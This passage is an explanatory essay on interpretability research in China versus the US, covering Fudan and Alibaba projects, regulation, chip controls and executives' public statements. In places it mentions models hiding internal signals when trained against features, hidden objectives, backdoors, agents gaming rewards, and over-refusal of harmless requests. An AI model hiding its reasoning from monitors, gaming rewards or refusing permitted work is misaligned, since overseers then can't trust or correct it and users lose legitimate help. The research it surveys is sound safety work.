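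In April 2026 the group combined these heads with transcoders to make what it calls a complete replacement model for Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) demonstrates it on the sentence about Dallas and Austin. Anthropic's original tracing could show that information about Dallas had reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention had moved it there. The Fudan version also traces which features caused one word to attend to another.

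This fills a gap in the method, but the demonstration is a diagram of the stand-in model. Confirming the diagram would require intervening in the real model, as Anthropic did when it swapped "Texas" for "California".

### When concepts form during training

Most interpretability research examines a finished model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), also at Fudan, followed features through training. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 snapshots during training, and chose 32 snapshots between step 0 and step 143,000.

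The difficulty is knowing that a feature in one snapshot is the same feature as in another. The researchers dealt with this by training a single dictionary, known as a crosscoder, on all the snapshots at once. For snapshot t,

x(t) ≈ a₁d₁(t) + a₂d₂(t) + … + aₘdₘ(t).

All snapshots share the same a's, which measure how active each feature is on a piece of text, but each snapshot has its own patterns d. If a concept does not yet exist at snapshot t, its pattern does not help rebuild the activity there, and the training penalty shrinks the pattern towards zero. The length of dᵢ(t) therefore measures how strongly the model represents concept i at that stage.

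Most features began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the model mainly learned simple statistics, such as how common each word is. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Most features lasted once they had formed.

The researchers also report that more complex features tend to peak later, but the relationship is weak. They had Claude Sonnet 4 score 100 features for complexity, and the correlation between score and timing was 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

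A crosscoder could eventually show how an unwanted tendency develops gradually during training. Deliberately planted flaws may be poor imitations of such tendencies. So far Ge and colleagues, who presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, have studied ordinary language patterns in models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. They have not looked for deception or studied the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

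### Backup routes in a circuit

Researchers often look for circuits by switching off one component of a model at a time and keeping those whose loss changes the answer. Another Chinese contribution, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), points out that this method can miss important mechanisms. Two of the four authors are at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

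They describe a circuit in terms of logic gates. In an AND gate, both inputs have to be present, so switching off either one changes the result and reveals that it matters. In an OR gate, either input is enough:

| Component A | Component B | Result with an AND gate | Result with an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Yes | Yes |
| Off | On | No | Yes |
| On | Off | No | Yes |
| Off | Off | No | No |

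A researcher who switches off only A, then only B, will see no change in the OR gate's output and may conclude that neither component matters. Chen and colleagues also use a third type of gate, the ADDER. They attribute incomplete circuits to OR gates that the standard methods only partly detect. Incomplete methods can also return different circuits on different runs.

Testing every pair of components would reveal a simple OR gate, but a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, and even that search would miss a mechanism with two backups. This matters for audits because a model could have more than one route to a harmful action, and an engineer who disabled one might wrongly believe the model was safe.

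### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

The most substantial company project is *Qwen-Scope*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team. Its 14 groups of sparse autoencoders cover every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The team trained the autoencoders on samples of Alibaba's own pre-training data, which outsiders do not have. Fudan had to use a public text collection for its work on Llama.

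Anthropic presents interpretability mainly as a way to find hidden problems, while the Qwen team presents it as a set of tools for building better models. In one example, a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering an English question. The researchers ranked the features active in the answer, found one for the Chinese language, and turned it down while the model was running. The answer then stayed in English.

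They also used features to detect toxic messages in 13 languages. For each language they compared 2,000 toxic examples with 2,000 clean ones and chose the features that were active much more often in the toxic set. The detector flags a message if any of the chosen features is active. In English its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.90. Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

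This result looks better for sparse autoencoders than Google DeepMind's of March 2025, in which an ordinary probe beat sparse autoencoder features. But the Qwen team reports no comparison with that kind of probe. Its score shows that the features work, but not that they work better than a simpler method. Half of the test set was toxic, and toxic messages are rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the detector's alarms there.

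Another experiment used features to improve safety training. The researchers looked for safety-related features that the existing training examples never activated, then had a language model write new examples and kept only those that did activate them. They compared the results on harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer:

| Safety examples used | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
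|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 unguided synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 guided by features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The feature-guided set of 8,000 examples came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000 ordinary ones. But its whole gain over 8,000 ordinary examples came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more attacks succeeded. A company with many customers would still welcome the change, since needless refusals annoy people.

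### Training on the features themselves

The Qwen team went on to train models directly on features, which Amodei had warned developers about because a model may keep the behaviour and hide the signal. To stop unwanted switches into Chinese, the team added a penalty to the training of several models:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, f − α).

Here f is the activity of a Chinese-language feature while the model processes text in another language, α is the feature's usual activity on such text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless f exceeds α.

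In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of answers that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. In the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, only slightly below the 0.70% that two other methods achieved.

The risk Amodei described is small in this case because anybody can see Chinese characters in an English answer. The researchers measured success by checking the text, so they would have noticed if the model had merely moved its "Chinese" signal elsewhere. There is no such check for deception. Deng and colleagues do not say whether Alibaba trains its commercial models this way.

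They chose a different approach for models that get stuck repeating themselves. They found features that became very active during endless repetition, and turning these up made a normally working model repeat itself. But the same features were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so penalising them could have damaged a useful ability. This illustrates Nanda's warning that a feature may represent more than its label suggests.

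The team used the repetition features to produce bad examples for training. In each round of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and training favours the better ones. Endless repetition is rare, so ordinary training has few chances to discourage it. The researchers turned up the repetition features for one answer in each group, and the model learned to avoid the resulting repetition. Repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models they tried. They had first tried to produce good answers the same way, but this failed because turning up a feature cannot supply the precise steps of a correct solution.

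People can check the results of all these projects in the model's output, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommended in its "pragmatic" programme. The Qwen team's list of future directions includes monitoring for deception and hidden objectives, which is the part closest to Anthropic's 2027 goal, but the team has not yet done it.

Alibaba Cloud promoted the release by saying that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". An American executive might make the same claim, but this one came from a company post rather than from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

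### A second team at Alibaba

In June 2026 another Alibaba unit published its own sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, with a co-author at Beijing Institute of Technology. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) are not the Fudan researchers with the same surnames. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* studies three versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, whereas nearly all of Qwen-Scope uses models from before that stage. The difference matters for safety research because models learn much of their tendency to refuse requests during that later training.

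To find features for refusal, the researchers wrote an exchange in which a user asks how to hack a computer and the assistant declines. They noted which features were active in the reply and showed that strengthening selected ones could push the models towards refusing. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick, but it would count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal and miss a refusal in unusual words.

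The team needed only 14 Nvidia H20 chips, a tiny fraction of what Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek has, so a shortage of chips would not stop a leading Chinese company from doing research on this scale. To save computing power, the team covered only the first nine layers of the largest of its three models. Studying a frontier model in the same detail would take far more computing power.

Alibaba is a very large company with its own cloud business, so its research is weak evidence of what smaller firms such as Moonshot or MiniMax do.

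### The trouble with counting papers

A comparison of Chinese and American research by number of papers would depend heavily on the rules for assigning papers to countries. The paper on logic gates has two authors in Xi'an, one in Hong Kong and one in Singapore. It counts as Chinese if one author at a mainland university is enough, as half Chinese if each author gets an equal share, and as Singaporean if only the last author's university counts.

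Interpretability is just as hard to define. A search for *kejieshixing* could inflate the Chinese total with papers on explainability, while a search for "sparse autoencoder" would miss papers on probes and much else. Papers also differ greatly in size, but a count would treat Qwen-Scope the same as a short study of a single circuit.

A fair comparison would use the same definition of interpretability and the same rule for counting authors in both countries, and would preferably separate mechanistic work from the rest. The Fudan and Alibaba projects show that China has capable interpretability researchers, but not how many it has or whether it produces more or less of this research than the United States.

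### Chinese models as subjects for foreign researchers

Researchers outside China also use Chinese models for interpretability, because Alibaba releases the parameters of many Qwen models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved Anthropic's Jacobian lens in October 2026 as part of the company's fellowship programme. Their public demonstration lets anyone use the method on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in a browser, though the public cannot use it on Anthropic's own models.

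Participants in the fellowship programme wrote a free software library for circuit tracing that first supported small models from Google and Meta. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, the library now supports Qwen3-4B as well. Lin and colleagues also describe a draft attempt to repeat Anthropic's research on emotion concepts in six open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

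Researchers can use these projects to check Anthropic's methods independently. If a technique works on both Claude and Qwen, it probably reflects something general about language models rather than a quirk of one company's training. The projects don't replace access to Claude, because the open models they use are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and finding no hidden objective in a Qwen model provides no evidence about whether Claude has one.

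The exchange also complicates Amodei's argument for chip controls, in which he treats interpretability as something the democracies should develop while they are ahead. Anthropic published a method, Fudan researchers extended it to attention, and an international website runs the result on an Alibaba model. Researchers in both countries can now use the improved tool.

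## Why Chinese company heads seldom raise interpretability

Apart from Yang Zhilin, who remarked that an accurate model would not need explaining, no Chinese company head seems to have said publicly why he seldom raises interpretability. Any account of their reasons is therefore partly inference. The best direct evidence comes from people who visited the companies in 2026.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July. Graylin found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". If so, their executives seldom raise interpretability because they seldom discuss safety research of any kind. This doesn't explain why the companies see safety this way.

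### Scarce chips and cheap research

At the AGI-Next summit in January, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said American companies put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while Alibaba uses the vast majority of its own just to deliver what it has to.

In the unconfirmed transcript of his investor meeting, which the financial site Gelonghui also published, Liang Wenfeng attributes every gap with the United States to computing power. He includes the gap in talent, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments. He estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting chips for research.

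Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because a company short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing. They have an interest in making this argument because they want the restrictions lifted, but it is plausible for tests that require running a large model many thousands of times.

A chip shortage wouldn't stop an executive from mentioning interpretability in an interview, and it is a much less plausible obstacle to interpretability research, since one of Alibaba's teams trained its sparse autoencoders on only 14 chips. Liang also told investors that employees whose own projects need little computing power don't have to coordinate with anyone.

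Limited attention to interpretability fits the evidence better. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, covers six Chinese companies. It found that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were mostly hiring people to improve language models or build products on them. Interpretability was not among the eight areas of work it compared, which ranged from coding to wearable devices, though this partly reflects the researchers' choice of categories.

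But Chinese developers have worked on other kinds of safety. *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, ran headlines in autumn 2026 about a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards, and curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Users or testers can see most of these problems without examining a model's internals, which may be why the companies addressed them before interpretability.

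If a shortage of chips were the obstacle, interest in interpretability should grow as Chinese companies buy more of them. DeepSeek will be a good test, because Liang plans to spend most of his new money on chips. If he has several times the computing power in two years and still says nothing about interpretability, the shortage was probably not the reason.

### Professors and state-backed laboratories

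A company head may also leave interpretability to others. In the same WAIC report, Triolo describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, with no single national institute in charge. Shanghai AI Laboratory includes interpretability in its AI45 safety programme, and leading universities publish on it internationally. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how another part of the network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, emerged.

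The host of the American podcast Cognitive Revolution came to a similar view after spending two weeks in China in July. In the notes to *Nathan Goes to China*, he says that China has no equivalent of the independent American non-profits where most Western safety research began, and that professors do the work instead. He cites a Concordia AI database in which the number of Chinese safety papers rises from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Recent papers include *SafeSeek*, on finding the circuits responsible for a model's safety behaviour.

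He also suspects that companies and officials have settled on leaving safety standards to the government, and that a company might seem to overstep by publishing its own. He offers this as a guess at why Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul never published the risk frameworks they had promised. If he is right, a Chinese executive would have a reason not to announce a safety goal and tell competitors to work harder on the same problem, as Amodei did in April 2025.

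One Chinese laboratory head, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, speaks prominently about safety. In 2024 he proposed that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". His laboratory trains its own large models and has commercial operations, according to Triolo. This comparison excludes him because the laboratory is state-backed. Including him would make Chinese company heads appear more vocal about safety, though not necessarily about interpretability.

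The division of labour is a poor explanation for Alibaba, which has two interpretability teams. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, could promote their results without taking over anyone else's role. Delegation isn't particular to Chinese companies either, since Nanda has spoken about interpretability at Google DeepMind far more than Hassabis has.

### What Chinese rules ask companies to explain

Chinese companies deal with AI regulators much more often than American companies do. According to the podcast notes, they are in contact every week, and sometimes every day, with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which keeps a register of approved AI services. A provincial office reviews a service before the national office does. For about six months in 2023, companies with models ready to launch had to wait while officials wrote the standards.

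According to Graylin, these officials focus on whether a model's output follows state content rules and avoids politically sensitive topics. They also regulate the service a company offers rather than the model behind it. For example, a 2026 regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company can comply with such a rule without knowing anything about its model's features.

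The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard for chatbots and similar services, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the country's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms, not emerging risks from the most advanced models. Amodei gives those emerging risks, such as deception, as his main reason for studying the inside of models.

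Chinese officials do ask for explainability, though. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes explainability, and a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists poor interpretability first among the risks the framework treats as intrinsic to AI. But the framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC uses yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

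China's binding laws require more modest explanations. Under the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI require companies to tell inspectors, on request, where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. A lender could satisfy the first duty by naming the factors that counted against an applicant. A developer could probably satisfy the second by describing the model's architecture and training. That last point is an inference from the wording, but officials probably don't expect circuit diagrams, which Anthropic cannot produce for most of Claude's answers.

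The official guidance has since moved closer to Amodei's worries. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In the preface to version 3.0 (2026), the committee warns that models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. Not all state-affiliated experts have treated the problem as urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a major think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

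When officials presented version 3.0 in September, they talked about testing, identifying AI-made content and tracing problems to their source. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC, who wanted better routine tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak safeguards. Nobody in the article mentions explainability. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and testers cannot try every input, so white-box methods might well help detect backdoors.

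Chinese regulation gives executives little compliance reason to discuss interpretability, but that does not explain why they lack other reasons. TC260 put explainability into its guidance seven months before Amodei's essay, so an executive who only repeated official priorities could have mentioned it, yet the word appears nowhere in Liang's four-hour transcript. American law requires no more than Chinese law does, and Amodei raised the subject anyway. If the CAC began to require tests of models' internal activity and company heads still ignored the subject, the lack of a legal requirement could no longer be the main reason.

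### Models that outsiders can examine

Most leading Chinese companies release their models' parameters, so a university group can look for features in Qwen without asking Alibaba. An executive might reasonably feel no need to promise an inspection that anybody can carry out, though no source reports a Chinese company head saying so.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said on a panel in March 2024 that with open models "it's easier for us to verify and review" (*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, translated by Bit Wise, 2024). But he did not treat openness as a substitute for safety work, since he also wanted every new model to pass a safety certification and suggested that AI companies might spend 10 or 15% of their research budgets on safety.

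The companies mostly give reasons other than interpretability for releasing open models. Lin told the January summit that Alibaba released a small model with 1.8 billion parameters after a colleague pointed out that many students could not afford to experiment on one with 7 billion. Releasing it would help them graduate on time. University interpretability groups need small open models, so Alibaba has helped the field, but Lin didn't present this as a way to reassure the public. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, told Zhang's panel that openness depends on a company's position in the market. He said the leader will keep its models closed, while the third or fourth company may open them to catch up.

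Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an American researcher's account of his visits in spring 2026, describes ByteDance as the only leading Chinese developer that keeps its models closed. If the heads of the other companies seldom discuss interpretability because their models are open, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, should discuss it more than they do.

### Engineers without an Olah

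*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of visits to Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen team and several others, reports that far fewer Chinese than American researchers had developed opinions about the long-term social risks of AI or wanted to influence them. When asked more philosophical questions, the Chinese researchers seemed to regard them as "a category error". The post first attributed this to humility, but a correction added that the researchers had also grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change.

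A commenter who claimed to work at one of the companies wrote that building superintelligence requires thinking about society, politics and morality as well as science, but that an engineering mindset and power often crowd out those perspectives.

This is good evidence about why Chinese executives say little about deception or human control, but weaker evidence about why they seldom raise interpretability, since much of that work is ordinary engineering. The Qwen team, for example, did not need a philosophy of mind to weaken a feature that made a model switch languages.

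The more specific explanation is that no leading Chinese company seems to have anyone like Chris Olah among its founders. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, told the summit that his Tsinghua laboratory was doing well in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs (ways of computing with linked facts) when it stopped both in 2019 to work on large models. Before that he had built AMiner, a search system for academic papers. He has been a researcher for 20 years, but he did not come to large models through interpretability research.

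Chinese companies also hire younger staff. Their technical job postings asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American companies, according to Wu and colleagues. Chinese students already do interpretability research, but new graduates are less likely than a co-founder to persuade the chief executive to champion it.

This explanation is an inference. It would be weaker if a Chinese founder who had built a career in interpretability did not discuss it publicly, or if someone with no connection to the field talked about it as prominently as Amodei has.

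### An argument that comes with chip controls

A Chinese executive who praised Amodei's 2025 essay would also be endorsing its argument for keeping his own company short of chips.

Chinese readers follow American AI leaders closely, and Bit Wise notes that several Chinese outlets quickly translate any prominent interview. Amodei is a familiar and unpopular figure. The account that translated a June 2026 interview with him, which Huxiu reposted as *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026), warns readers that his remarks have never been very friendly to "the great Eastern power" and tells them to judge for themselves. Without being asked, he brings up interpretability in the interview as a field where Anthropic and Google DeepMind spur each other on. The summary above the interview reports his support for chip controls, so Chinese readers encountered the two subjects together, along with a warning about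 Amodei.

Other Chinese reactions concern American safety arguments in general. Graylin's contacts named export controls and American blacklists as their main grievance, and several said a country that really cared about safety would let China have more computing power. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps trying to lead the safety conversation when it lacks even a basic federal framework for AI. A Chinese professor told the host of *Nathan Goes to China* that people there don't discuss *AI 2027*, a well-known American forecast of AI getting out of control, because it is "too political".

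No Chinese company head appears to have replied to Amodei's essay, and no source reports that any of them avoids interpretability because of him. The timing also counts against a political explanation. Yang gave his unenthusiastic answer more than a year before the essay appeared in April 2025. If politics had led Chinese executives to avoid the subject, they should have discussed it more before the essay than afterwards, but the few available earlier interviews show no sign that they did.

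Chinese engineers also seem able to separate Anthropic's work from its chief executive's opinions. *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes most Chinese AI developers as "obsessed with Claude", although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. Fudan's researchers openly build on Anthropic's circuit tracing.

Safety in general has become a respectable subject in China. In a July speech at WAIC, Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control and for systems to "keep AI under human control". Tencent's leaders made a similar promise about human control in November. They may have been following Xi, but their notes don't confirm it. A Chinese executive who wanted to promote interpretability could now present it as a way of carrying out Xi's wishes, without mentioning Amodei.

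### Fewer interviews and different questions

Some of the contrast may come from who gets interviewed. *Notes from inside China's AI labs* says that China has nothing that reliably turns scientists into celebrities, as the podcasts of Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman do in the United States. Hassabis and Musk both discussed looking inside models on Patel's podcast. Such podcasts run for hours, and their audiences enjoy technical detail. The difference in airtime alone could put American executives on record about interpretability much more often, even if Chinese executives held the same views.

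Interviewers also ask Chinese company heads different questions. According to Geopolitechs, people in the Chinese industry still worry mainly about chip restrictions, registering their models, content rules and copyright, so journalists who know their readers will ask about those. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers discuss AGI less than American ones do, with Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu among the exceptions. Interviewers often bring up interpretability after asking about AGI and its dangers, so less discussion of AGI probably means less discussion of interpretability.

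This may be changing. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that Liang and Tang have both recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But the Chinese word for safety never came up at Liang's investor meeting. His silence there probably had more to do with the audience than it seemed, and his public remarks may be more like those of his American counterparts.

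Measurement cannot explain the whole difference, because Yang was asked about interpretability and thought the answer lay in reducing errors. A proper test would compare long interviews in which hosts in both countries asked the same question. If the Chinese heads still had less to say, that would indicate a real difference.

### The quiet Americans

The heads of Meta and Microsoft also say little about interpretability, Musk of xAI has raised it once, and Altman has discussed it when asked. An explanation that depends on something found only in China cannot explain why these American executives seldom raise the subject.

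| Explanation | Does it fit the quiet American heads? |
|---|---|
| Scarce chips | No. Meta and Microsoft are among the world's biggest buyers |
| Others do the research and speak for it | Partly. American professors and staff researchers do much of the talking too |
| Rules that look at outputs | Partly. American law doesn't require interpretability, but no official approves a chatbot's content before launch |
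| Open weights | It fits Meta's earlier releases, but not OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed |
| No founder from the field | Yes, for Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
| Chip-control politics | No |
| Few interviews | No. Zuckerberg, Nadella, Musk and Altman all speak in public often |

The explanation that applies best to both countries is that Chinese AI companies lack a founder who came from interpretability research. It doesn't depend on a theory of Chinese culture or politics. But the only positive example is Anthropic, which has such a founder and a chief executive who talks publicly about interpretability.

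Safety practice shows a similar pattern. The host of *Nathan Goes to China* looked at Concordia AI's ratings of 47 models and at an American group's tests of how easily people can break models' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did best in both. He concluded that without those two companies, much of the reported safety gap between the United States and China would disappear. Some gap would remain, because Chinese models were still the easiest to break in the tests.

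Some American company heads are also silent about interpretability, which shows that an executive can be quiet about it without any of the pressures peculiar to China. Their reasons may still differ from those of Chinese heads. Zuckerberg may ignore interpretability because he is busy with products, and Liang because he is short of chips, and an outsider couldn't tell these reasons apart from their silence alone. The pressures peculiar to China might also matter to a Chinese executive who would otherwise have spoken.

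Silence about interpretability is also not good evidence that a company neglects safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) warns that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how their companies behave. Its reviewers also doubt interpretability as a safeguard, because "detection is not prevention". An executive in either country could share that doubt, fund training or containment instead, and so have a respectable reason to say little about interpretability.

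Among Chinese companies, Zhipu should have the strongest commercial reason to talk about interpretability. Wu and colleagues report that 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and that some of its job postings list government institutions and state-owned energy and finance companies as target clients. Such clients have more use for explanations than the users of companion apps, which are closer to MiniMax's business. In January, Zhipu's chief scientist came nearer to the subject than any other speaker when he proposed that machines should explain their own behaviour. But similar customers haven't made Microsoft's Nadella an advocate of interpretability. If Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has talked to banks and ministries about explaining decisions, he is more likely to have done so in sales presentations than in his interviews about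 AGI.
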